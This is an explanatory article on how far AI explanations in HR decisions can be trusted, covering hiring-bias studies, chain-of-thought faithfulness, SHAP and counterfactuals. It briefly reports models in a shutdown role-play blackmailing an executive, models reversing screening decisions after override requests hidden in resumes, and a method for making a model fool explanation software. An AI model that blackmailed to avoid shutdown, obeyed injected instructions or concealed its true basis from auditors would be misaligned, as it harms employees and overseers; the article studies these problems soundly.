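The claim of a reversal between generations is based on a single 2023 model, so it could be a quirk of that model. The prompts were also short and allowed only a one-word answer, so the study provides no evidence about stated reasons. Its null results resemble those Karvonen and Marks got before they added company details.

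Roy and colleagues found that surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no statistically significant difference in any of the four models they tested. In a parallel test with names common among five ethnic groups in the United States, they found 29 significant differences between groups, all in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the same resume, the models were more likely to hire a woman and rated her as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for her. This split matters more for existing employees. An employer who tested its assistant on promotion questions and found a small gap in favour of women might reasonably but wrongly assume that its pay suggestions did not disadvantage them.

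These results differ on which group gains and by how much, and the differences seem to depend on the model, the prompt and the question, so an old test is a poor guide to the current product. When an outside supplier replaces the language model behind an assistant such as Visier's, the hidden influence on an answer about Dana could shrink or reverse, and the assistant's stated reasons might not show the change.

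### Skewed reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that the chain of thought often helps to produce the model's decision, rather than just justifying one already made. Their evidence suggests that the hidden factor influences which sentences the model writes as it reasons.

Their clearest experiment gave a model multiple-choice questions, unrelated to hiring, with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each one they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of that reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

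As Macar and colleagues pasted more sentences of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model chose the professor's answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, with no one sentence responsible. If the reasoning had been only a cover story, pasting it in shouldn't have affected the answer. They call this effect "nudged reasoning". Hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait", which models often write before they reconsider, 30% less often.

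They then tested resumes, using the prompts from Karvonen and Marks and a small model, Qwen3-8B. They picked eight resumes on which the model's answers varied from run to run. For each resume and each version of the name, they generated 500 chains of thought. To measure a sentence's effect, they restarted the model just before and just after it and compared how often the model answered yes. They grouped sentences with similar meanings so that the results wouldn't depend on exact wording.

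Surprisingly, remarks that a candidate's earlier job was more senior pushed the answer towards no. Facts unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often did the same. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The correlation was modest (0.25) but unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups.

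Dana's invented test shows what such a percentage means. Suppose the sentence "Her recent sales record is thin" appears in 25% of chains without the leave entry and 55% with it, and that writing it lowers the chance of a yes by 31 points. The 30-point increase in how often the sentence appears then lowers the overall rate of yes by 9.3 points (0.30 × 31), which is 77.5% of the 12-point gap. The leave entry produces the other 2.7 points in some other way.

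In this example, the sentence about sales is true, and it did lower Dana's chances. Her manager could check every sentence in the reasoning against the file and find nothing wrong. A reader with one explanation can judge whether the reasons are accurate and relevant, but not how often the assistant gives them. A tester who compares several hundred explanations from each version of the file can see that the assistant raises thin sales far more often when the file mentions parental leave.

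The 77.5% figure needs some caution. It comes from one small model and eight resumes chosen because the model wavered on them, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight. The percentage is also based on the correlation between sentences and verdicts, which is weaker evidence than results from restarting the model. Macar and colleagues also accept that their hinted reasoning partly justifies a favoured answer, which is how other researchers describe the whole phenomenon. The two accounts may apply to different cases, and reasons that come after a verdict can't have affected it.

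An assistant can also state a reason that made no difference to its verdict. Macar and colleagues found an example in a role-play where models faced shutdown and could blackmail an executive to prevent it. The models sometimes wrote dramatic sentences about their own survival, but removing these had almost no effect on whether they blackmailed him. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

If a tester deletes "she missed her sales target" from the assistant's reasoning, the model may write much the same thing two sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. They also found that handwritten sentences pasted into the reasoning had little effect, while sentences the model had itself produced at that point had much more. A tester who inserts her own objection and sees no change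 shouldn't conclude that the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

How far a chain of thought can be trusted probably depends on the task. Karvonen and Marks suggest that it may be a better guide on hard problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach an answer at all. A model doesn't need written steps to accept or reject a resume, and the same is surely true of a promotion. Developers' own researchers have been guarded about trusting chains of thought. A 2025 Anthropic paper is titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In another paper from that year, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes call the chance to monitor chains of thought "new and fragile".

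### When the decision and the reasons contradict each other

Some faults are visible in a single answer. Roy and colleagues tested what happens when someone without the authority to override a screening decision tries to do so. In some tests the request came from a member of staff, and in others it was hidden in the resume. They compared each model's assessment before and after the attempt in 2,191 cases where the original decision differed from the one requested.

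The models kept their decision in 2,098 cases, and only 8 of those had a new problem with the justification. They reversed their decision in the other 93 cases, all of which had a new problem. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to fit, although the resume was the same. In another, the model changed its decision from shortlist to reject, but its explanation still supported shortlisting.

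The 93 out of 93 result is not very remarkable, because the candidate's qualifications hadn't changed and a model that reversed its decision had to either misdescribe the evidence or give reasons that no longer fitted. Roy and colleagues give examples of what they count as a problem but don't define it, so another team might count differently. Still, the result supports an easy check. If an assistant's advice on Dana changes overnight, a reviewer can compare both sets of reasons with the file. A requirement that went from "not met" to "met" without any new evidence points to tampering or a malfunction. The check works better if the system stores evidence, exceptions and verdicts separately.

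Roy and colleagues checked whether the reasons agreed with the decision and the resume, and they say this can't establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. The figure of 8 out of 2,098 therefore doesn't prove that the reasons are nearly always faithful. In the invented parental-leave test, all 200 explanations could pass such a check.

Agreement with the resume was also unreliable in ordinary use. When Roy and colleagues had the models go through a checklist of qualifications, the proportion of removed qualifications they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Somebody still has to check an assistant's promotion assessment against the employee's file, even if it looks rigorous because it covers the criteria one by one.

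They also found that something outside the file, the order of the resumes, affected the choice. All four models chose the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. A manager who asks whether to promote Dana or a colleague could therefore get a different answer by swapping the names in the question. He would be unlikely to guess this from the assistant's reasons, but he could check by asking the question both ways.

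### Reasons that change when the facts don't

A related question is whether an explanation stays the same when only irrelevant details change. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Workday, tested this with recommendation data from an invented online shop, not personnel files. The team gave four models a shopper's history and a recommended product and asked them to explain the recommendation. They then altered the history, for instance by adding accidental clicks, shuffling the order of events or deleting some details, and asked for an explanation of the same recommendation.

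Pairs of explanations scored an average of 0.51 for similarity, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The score combines four measures. Length was the most stable, at 0.71, followed by overall wording at 0.60, key terms at 0.48 and sentence structure at 0.38. The largest model scored about 8% higher than the smallest ones.

Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an article for customers, concludes that the models substantially rewrote their explanations even after trivial changes. The figures don't quite support that. Zhang and colleagues don't report how similar two explanations are when the history is unchanged, and language models rarely word things the same way twice. If that similarity score were also about 0.51, the changes to the history would have had no effect. The results give a hint of this, since the score was only 1.7% lower after severe changes than after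 mild ones.

The wording measure is also crude. It compares which words appear and how often, so "Dana met her target but missed her deadline" and "Dana missed her target but met her deadline" would count as identical. Two explanations with the same meaning but different words would score poorly.

The idea is still useful for HR if a baseline is added. A tester could ask about Dana 50 times with an unchanged file and 50 times with a new desk number, then compare the meaning of the reasons given. If "limited leadership experience" is the main reason in 80% of the first set and 30% of the second, something is wrong even if the advice stays the same. Workday recommends evaluating an explanation separately from the recommendation it accompanies, and notes that the study didn't test its workplace examples.

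However, stability can't show that the stated reasons are faithful. An assistant that cited "limited leadership experience" every time, whatever was in the file, would get a perfect stability score.

### Looking inside the model

All of these tests treat the model as a sealed box. Researchers can sometimes open it and work with activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks used this approach to correct the bias they had found, in four models whose internals are public. Their correction works as follows for race:

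1. They ran the model on short artificial scenarios, some about people described as White and others about people described as Black, and recorded the activations.
2. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, scaled so that naturally variable numbers didn't dominate. The result is a direction, $u$, along which the model's activations differ by race.
3. They found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, $b$.
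4. When the model later read a resume, they moved every set of activations, $v$, to the halfway point: $v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$. The term $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction.

If the two groups average 5 and 1 on this scale, the halfway point is 3. A resume at 4.6 moves down by 1.6, and one at 1.2 moves up by 1.8. Both end at 3, and nothing else about them changes. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

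The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The correction also worked when the college was the only clue to race, even though the direction it used came from unrelated scenarios. This supports the view that the college gap was at least partly about race.

As a side effect of the correction, Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less. In the realistic hiring set-up, its overall interview rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to removing the bias. But closing the 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group's rate would raise the average by only 6 points, so the correction must also have made this model more lenient in general.

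An employer could use such a correction to remove a known influence, but the assistant's stated reasons would be no more faithful about the influences that remain. Each influence also needs its own direction. To correct for parental leave, someone would first have to suspect that it mattered and then build a set of examples to find its direction.

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, imagine a tool that would let recruiters use such methods. A recruiter would select a phrase in an assessment, such as "limited leadership potential", and see which parts of the resume and which of the model's internal patterns contributed to it. The recruiter could then swap a suspected pattern between two matched resumes and see whether the assessment changed. The tool is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on hiring decisions.

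Huang and colleagues point out that finding a pattern for gender inside a model doesn't prove that gender affected the recommendation. A model that processes a file containing "she" will encode the word in some form, if only to get the pronouns right. The swap is needed to test for an effect, and it applies the change-one-fact test to activations instead of the file. They also warn that methods which translate activations into plain language may produce descriptions that the model's computation doesn't support, which would leave a reviewer with a second fluent explanation to test.

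For now, these methods require access that most employers don't have. An HR assistant built on an outside supplier's commercial model sends text to the supplier and gets text back, but the activations stay with the supplier. The employer can still edit copies of a file and count the answers the assistant gives for each version.

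## Explanations added to predictive scores

An HR assistant can answer the manager's third question, about Dana's chance of resigning, by fetching a score from a separate predictive model. Such a model takes a fixed list of facts and normally gives the same score for the same file. Software can therefore run it on thousands of altered copies of the file and measure how each fact affects the score. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations both rely on this kind of testing. A language model may then turn the results into sentences, which adds another possible source of error.

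### How personnel records become a score

Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants*, used the personnel files of a large Italian financial company to build models that predict resignation. Of the 5,767 employee records, 309 (5.4%) belonged to people who had resigned. The models used 14 facts from each record, including salary, performance premium, job, age, sex, tenure and working hours.

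The team left out education, number of children and ratings of potential because most employees who had left had no entry for them. The company deletes some personal details when people leave. With those fields included, a model could have learned that a blank meant a resignation, which would be useless for predicting who leaves next.

They set some records aside for testing and trained several models on the rest. The best performer was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the record. Because leavers were so rare, they also generated artificial records to balance the two groups.

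Balancing the training records so that half are leavers changes what the score means. A score of 80% means 4 to 1 odds of leaving among those balanced records. In the company's own data, stayers outnumbered leavers by almost 18 to 1, so the same score corresponds to a risk of about 18%. An assistant that reported the raw score as "an 80% chance of resigning" would overstate the risk more than fourfold.

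The same procedure can produce a performance score by using past ratings instead of resignations. The model then predicts how managers would rate an employee, including any bias in their ratings.

A score that works in one company may also fail in another. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied three large employers in Mexico that hire warehouse, coffee-shop and retail staff. New hires answered 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control, and each firm had its own model to predict who would stay beyond 90 days. Each model ranked a randomly chosen stayer above a randomly chosen leaver at least 85% of the time at its own firm, but did no better than chance at the other two. Among mid-range scores for emotional control, a higher score raised predicted retention at two firms and lowered it at the third.

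These results come from a questionnaire given to new hires, so they don't show how well models based on the files of longer-serving employees would transfer. But they give an employer good reason to ask whose records a vendor used to train its resignation model.

### Dividing Dana's score between two facts

Suppose a simple invented model uses only two facts about Dana. Fact A is that several years have passed since her last promotion, and fact B is that her pay is below the median for her role. The model gives these risks:

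| Facts present | Risk of resigning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Dana's score is 0.60, which is 0.30 above the starting point. Fact A adds 0.10 on its own but 0.15 when B is already included, so its contribution depends on the order in which the facts are added. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, averages each fact's contribution over every possible order.

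1. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.40 and gets 0.10. B then raises it to 0.60 and gets 0.20.
2. If B comes first, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.45 and gets 0.15. A then raises it to 0.60 and also gets 0.15.
3. The average for A is (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. The average for B is (0.20 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.175.

The two facts together add 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method gives each half of that extra.

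The general formula, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give it in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of facts, $S$ is any group of facts that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average score given only the facts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $j$. For Dana's two facts, this share is always one half.

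The values add up to the gap between the starting point and the score, and a fact that never changes the score gets zero. The Italian company's 14 facts can form 16,384 groups, so software often estimates the values or uses shortcuts. The best-known method for this is SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

### The choice of baseline

Most models can't run with a fact missing. To calculate a score "without" Dana's pay, the software fills in the pay of other people, and somebody has to choose those people. In the example above, the comparison was with colleagues who had a recent promotion and above-median pay. Other comparisons give other explanations of the same score:

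| Dana's comparison group | Baseline | Promotion (A) | Pay (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently promoted, paid above the median | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Recently promoted, paid below the median | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Not promoted for years, paid above the median | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

Low pay is the larger factor in the first row and not a factor in the second, although neither Dana nor the model has changed. If everyone on her team earns below the median, comparing her with them will hide the effect of low pay. The assistant should therefore name the comparison group. "Compared with recently promoted colleagues on above-median pay, low pay adds 17.5 points to Dana's score" is clumsy, but a reader can tell what the number means.

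### What an attribution says about resignations

A Shapley value describes how the model calculates a score, but it doesn't establish why anyone resigns. For example, the company in the Italian study paid some employees retention incentives to stay for an agreed period. In one employee's attributions, these incentives appeared to increase the risk of leaving.

Manafi Varkiani and colleagues explain that the company gave the incentives to people it already thought likely to leave. The record of an incentive often stayed in the database after the incentive had expired, which was when people tended to leave. These records helped predict departures, but a manager who thought the incentives caused them might cancel the incentives and lose those employees sooner.

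The study is less careful with some other facts. Bonuses also appeared to increase the risk, and the team suggests this is because the most committed employees burn out, but none of the 14 facts measures burnout. It is equally possible that staff who earn bonuses get more offers from competitors. To find out whether a pay rise or shorter hours would keep people, the company would have to try these changes, ideally with a randomly chosen group, and compare the results.

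*Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) also infers causes from a resignation model's attributions, presenting them as a way to understand "what drives an employee's turnover intention". *Mitigating Attrition* (2025) treats attributions more cautiously, as a starting point for looking into causes.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software edits copies of an employee's record, runs the model on each copy and keeps those whose score crosses a chosen threshold. It then usually picks the copy with the fewest or smallest changes. The designer can forbid changes to certain facts.

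Suppose the company labels any score of 0.50 or more "high risk", and a fuller version of the model also uses training and age. The software might produce these two statements:

- "If Dana had completed the leadership course, her risk would be 0.48."
- "If Dana were 50 instead of 34, her risk would be 0.41."

Dana could sign up for the course, but she can't change her age. The statement about age is still useful because it shows that the model treats younger employees as a greater risk. In the Italian company's records, 15.9% of people aged 25 or under had resigned, compared with 1.4% of those over 50. There would therefore be good statistical reason to use age in a model, but that doesn't settle whether an employer should act on such a score.

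Raising Dana's pay to the median would also bring her score below the threshold, to 0.40, and so would promoting her, to 0.45. Only the company can make those changes. A promotion usually comes with a pay rise, and the two together would bring her score to 0.30, so an explanation that changes only the promotion describes something that rarely happens.

Like attributions, counterfactuals describe the model. Completing the course would lower Dana's score, but perhaps only because people who already plan to stay are more likely to enrol. In that case, completing it would not make her less likely to resign.

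When several explanations are valid, an employer can also choose a convenient one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that someone choosing among several explanations can often find one that leaves out sensitive facts. Suppose Dana's risk would also have fallen below 0.50 without her parental leave. An employer that showed her only the statement about the course would be telling the truth but hiding the more important fact. Hiding it would be harder if she could ask about particular facts, for example, "Would the result have been different without my leave?"

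### Correlated facts and conflicting methods

Personnel facts tend to be correlated; pay, for instance, rises with tenure and rank. If the software fills in each missing fact separately, it can create a 22-year-old trainee on a director's salary. The model's training data included no one like that, so its score may be close to arbitrary, but the average used to calculate Dana's attribution still includes it.

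Correlation also lets one fact act as a proxy for another. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used survey data from employees of private companies in Saudi Arabia. In a sample of employees whom the paper's model predicted would leave, 53% of the women had one to five years of work experience, compared with 26% of the men. Sex was not an input to the model, so its attributions could list experience but not sex. A reader who saw no mention of sex could wrongly conclude that the model treated men and women alike.

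Different methods can also give different numbers for the same score. One simple method removes each fact from Dana's complete file and records the drop, which gives 0.15 for promotion and 0.20 for pay. Another adds each fact to the baseline separately and gives 0.10 and 0.15. The first pair adds up to 0.05 too much and the second to 0.05 too little, while the Shapley values fit exactly. The results differ because each method treats the extra risk from the combination differently, not because any calculation is wrong. With a dozen facts, the choice of method can change which fact ranks highest.

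In the Italian data, bonuses, retention incentives and working hours had little importance across the workforce, but all three raised the score of the employee the study examined in detail. A company-wide ranking of what predicts resignations is therefore a poor way to explain Dana's score to her manager.

### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Attributions can be made misleading on purpose. Popoola and Sheppard trace research on this to 2019, when Aïvodji and colleagues described "fairwashing", which is building a second, simpler model that approximates the real one and looks fair, then presenting it as the explanation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to deceive SHAP and LIME directly. LIME explains a score by fitting a simple formula to the model's output on altered copies of a file.

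A dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies of employee records that explanation software uses to test a model. These copies often contain odd combinations, such as a trainee with high pay, so the developer adds a component that detects them. The model then bases real employees' scores on sex, but switches to something harmless, such as the length of the commute, when a record looks artificial. Because the explanation software tests the model mostly on artificial records, it reports that the commute determined the score.

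*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that used only a protected fact, and SHAP and LIME ranked irrelevant facts highest. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect such manipulation, but none can rule it out in general, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*.

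Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because this depends on assumptions about cause and effect that the data can't settle. A tester can still find particular cases of bias by copying a real employee's file and changing only the recorded sex. The copy looks realistic, so the hidden component has little to recognise it by. The same test of changing one fact works on a language model's stated reasons, but it takes fewer runs here because each file needs only one.

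Employees are probably more likely to encounter an explanation picked as the most flattering of several true counterfactuals than the attack on SHAP, because only the attack requires deliberate engineering.

### When a language model narrates the numbers

Few managers can interpret "pay: +0.175", so an assistant may have a language model write a narrative explanation, which gives the reasons for the score in prose beside it. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this step on its own. Each prompt contained a description of the data, the meaning of SHAP values, the person's details alongside typical values for people with a favourable result, and the three most important facts with their SHAP values. These were followed by a request for an explanation, with rules for its content and style.

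They had five language models write narratives for 100 cases in each of four data sets, covering credit, schools, law students and the Saudi employees. For the employees, they imagined that a prediction of leaving would cost the person a promotion. The results for these 100 employees were:

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
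| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.0% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 64.0% | 87.3% |

Direction errors are the most serious because they can turn a point in the employee's favour into a point against them. Across all four data sets, 86% of them did so. In the Saudi data, one to five years of experience lowered the predicted risk in every case, but GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience goes with stability and commitment. This contradicts the attribution in the model's prompt, although the claim about experience is reasonable for employees in general.

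Women got more of these false explanations than men because more women had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important fact's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men. Relabelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their explanations, so the errors came from other values in the file rather than the recorded age.

The same model also gave employees with outside job offers explanations based on the false statement that they had few. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included sex, age and health, and in 20 of 38 when it left them out. Removing such protected facts from a prompt is a common precaution, but here it made the narratives less accurate.

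The two best models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups. An employer that uses a strong current model should expect fewer of these mistakes, although some employers will prefer a small model they can run on their own computers to keep personnel data in-house. The study used one prompt, with one narrative per case, so the exact percentages could change with different wording.

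One of the better models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still explained decisions differently to white and non-white applicants. In the law-school data, which do not cover job applicants or employees, it told 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. These assurances took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7% of the less important facts when the prompt disclosed protected traits, compared with 28.0% when it withheld them.

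Software can catch many narration errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used a language model to extract each fact's value, direction and rank from a narrative. Ordinary code then compared these with the SHAP table and sent a list of errors to the model that wrote the narrative, which corrected them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of this process cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%.

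*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which deals with education data, adds a check that the baseline, the stated contributions and any remainder add up to the score, and that every number in the text comes from the calculation. For Dana, 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.60.

An explanation can state a factor's value, direction and size correctly and still add unsupported claims. "Dana feels undervalued because her pay is below the median, which adds 17.5 points to her risk" does this, because the file contains nothing about how Dana feels. A fixed template, such as "Pay below the median: adds 17.5 points", leaves less room for such additions.

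### Attributions for single words

Some models score text, such as performance review comments, and an explanation may highlight the words that mattered most. In the Workday study *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such highlights are. They removed one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The word whose removal caused the largest fall counted as the most important.

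They then made small changes to the text, such as typos, deletions, reordered words, synonyms, or a translation into German and back, and checked whether the top word changed. They tested 64,800 cases, using six models, three collections of text, 200 texts from each, and 18 kinds and degrees of alteration. The texts were film reviews and news, so the results do not cover applicants or employees.

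The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the two older and much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for the four large language models. For the largest, Llama 70B, it changed in 8.3%. BERT and RoBERTa almost always kept the same answer when the top word changed. An employee who corrected a typo could therefore see a different "reason" for the same result.

The comparison can't separate the effect of model type from that of size, since every language model was at least 50 times larger than BERT or RoBERTa. The paper also gives no data to support its claim that auditors objected to unstable reasons in HR and compliance work. Stability also takes a lot of computation, since explaining a 200-word comment requires 201 runs of the model.

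As with stated reasons, a highlight can be stable without being faithful, and the study warns that a model can be "stably misleading". Suppose Dana's review calls her work both "excellent" and "outstanding". If the software removes either word, the other still supports a high score, so the model's confidence barely changes. Both words then look unimportant, and the software ranks a minor word such as "quarter" highest. This could happen with every version of the text, making the highlight stable but wrong each time.

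Removing words also produces sentences unlike those the model learned from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: the attribution must predict what happens when the input changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. An ordinary language model given text with words removed may not meet the second condition.

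### Models that people can read directly

Many of these problems arise because the explanation is separate from the calculation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of avoiding the separation in high-stakes decisions by using a model simple enough to read. Dana's invented model already qualifies:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 30 |
| Several years since last promotion | +10 |
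| Pay below the median | +15 |
| Both of the above | +5 |

Dana's manager can add up the 60 points himself, without choosing a comparison group or dividing the last five points between two facts. If Dana's promotion date is wrong, he can see exactly how correcting it would change the total.

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. In the Italian study, logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much like a points table, ranked a random leaver above a random stayer about 85% of the time. The figure was about 87% for a single decision tree and 99.9% for the random forest. Accuracy matters a great deal when few people leave. At the reported error rates, one of the logistic models would identify about 45 of the 62 leavers in a test group of 1,153 but also flag about 248 people who stayed, so only 15% of its warnings would be right.

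The forest's near-perfect result may overstate how well it predicts resignations, however. The records of stayers ran from 2012 to mid-2019, while the resignations dated from 2019 onwards, so a flexible model could have told the two groups apart by period, perhaps through pay levels. If people who resign early in the year also miss that year's premium, a low premium would be a result of leaving and could not help predict it. A fairer test would train the models on one year's employees and compare their predictions with the next year's resignations.

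Much other research can't settle the question because it uses invented employee records. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues note that companies rarely share HR data, so researchers often have to use artificial data. Ajmal and Deshpande, in *IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance*, describe one popular dataset, from IBM, as "a fictional data set". Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, used a version with hospital job titles and some altered outcomes. Their neural network was statistically comparable with logistic regression overall and better on one measure. SHAP identified overtime as a leading factor, but because the records are invented, this can only show how someone constructed the data. Yin and colleagues therefore present their suggestions for retaining staff as hypotheses.

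Free text is a harder obstacle for simple models, because a points table can't take three pages of review comments as input. A company could have a language model extract specific facts, such as "led a project: yes", attach the passage supporting each one, and then score them with a points table. A reviewer could check every entry but would still have to notice anything the language model had missed.

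A readable model can be as unfair as any other, and it can just as easily count a retention incentive as a cause of resignations. But anyone who opens its scoring table can see if it adds ten points to an employee's score for parental leave.

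## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A points table that anyone can read protects Dana only if a reviewer notices the bad entry and acts on it. Researchers test whether explanations help with this by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, showing an explanation to only some of them, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### What to count

Suppose reviewers at a large company decide 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of AI recommendations, 80 of which are correct and 20 wrong. Without explanations, the reviewers follow 85% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% and 85%. Each case has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who rejects wrong advice always ends up with the right decision. These invented rates give the following results:

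| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 68 | 76 |
| Correct advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected (errors caught) | 8 | 3 |
| **Right decisions** | **76** | **79** |

With explanations, the company's reviewers catch only 3 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8, so over-reliance has risen from 60% to 85%. The company could still truthfully report that explanations made its decisions more accurate, because reviewers also accept good advice in 8 cases where they would otherwise have rejected it.

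If the company applied every recommendation automatically, it would get 80 decisions right, more than in either column. Reviewers who accepted every recommendation would therefore score higher on accuracy, even though they would catch no errors. An employer that uses reviewers to catch errors needs to count the errors they catch.

With explanations, reviewers reject 8 fewer pieces of good advice but miss 5 more errors, so the explanations do net harm if missing an error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a piece of good advice. That could easily be true if most of the 20 errors are refusals to promote people who work part-time, because the company would then be repeating the same unfair decision.

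The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If only 70 of the 100 recommendations were correct and reviewers followed advice at the same rates, they would make 71.5 right decisions on average without explanations and 71 with them. Explanations would increase the number of right decisions only if more than about 71 recommendations were correct.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is a poor substitute for these counts, and ratings of trust or helpfulness are even less informative. In the example, agreement rises from 80% to 93%, which could happen whether reviewers had become better or worse at spotting mistakes.

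Dana's promotion has no verifiably correct answer, so experiments need another way to identify errors. Some test reviewers on cases with a known outcome, such as whether a student passed a course. Others compare reviewers' decisions with those of an expert panel, or show reviewers equally qualified candidates and check whether they consistently favor one group.

### How far people follow advice without an explanation

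Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how much biased AI recommendations influence people who get no explanation. They recruited participants in the United States through an online platform and analysed 1,526 resume screenings by 528 people. In each screening, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three people to interview. The results therefore concern job applicants rather than existing employees.

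Four of the five candidates were men with about equal qualifications. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, as shown by their names and the student and community groups on their resumes. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Participants did the first screening alone and the next three with recommendations that the researchers had scripted and presented as an AI's.

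Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate chose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates. For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, participants working alone chose two White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates.

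The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked the resumes. The AI then favoured White candidates for the same jobs about 74% of the time, and participants chose a White majority in 75% of screenings.

These figures measure how much recommendations influenced choices, not over-reliance as the table above uses the term. The resumes were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and it isn't unreasonable to let a recommendation break a tie. The unfairness appears only when many ties are broken the same way, so a reviewer looking at one case can't see it.

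Having a low opinion of the AI's recommendations gave participants limited protection against being influenced by them. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Experience of hiring or managing people had no detectable effect on the AI's influence, though both findings come from exploratory analyses.

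Compliance with such advice is already at 90%, so showing an explanation with it can't raise compliance much. The explanation could do a lot of good, though, if it gave people a reason to disagree.

### HR managers who liked explanations but misread them

Of the personnel experiments, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) has the most suitable participants. Kalff and Simbeck tested 410 HR managers in Germany on a dashboard that ranked job applicants, rebuilt from a vendor's advertising. The vendor's version gave its top candidate an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

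Every manager first saw the dashboard without explanations and then one of three versions with them. One version listed the important features behind the ranking, a simplified form of feature attribution. Another gave counterfactual explanations, and the third described the model's general ranking criteria. For each dashboard, the managers rated qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, then answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills".

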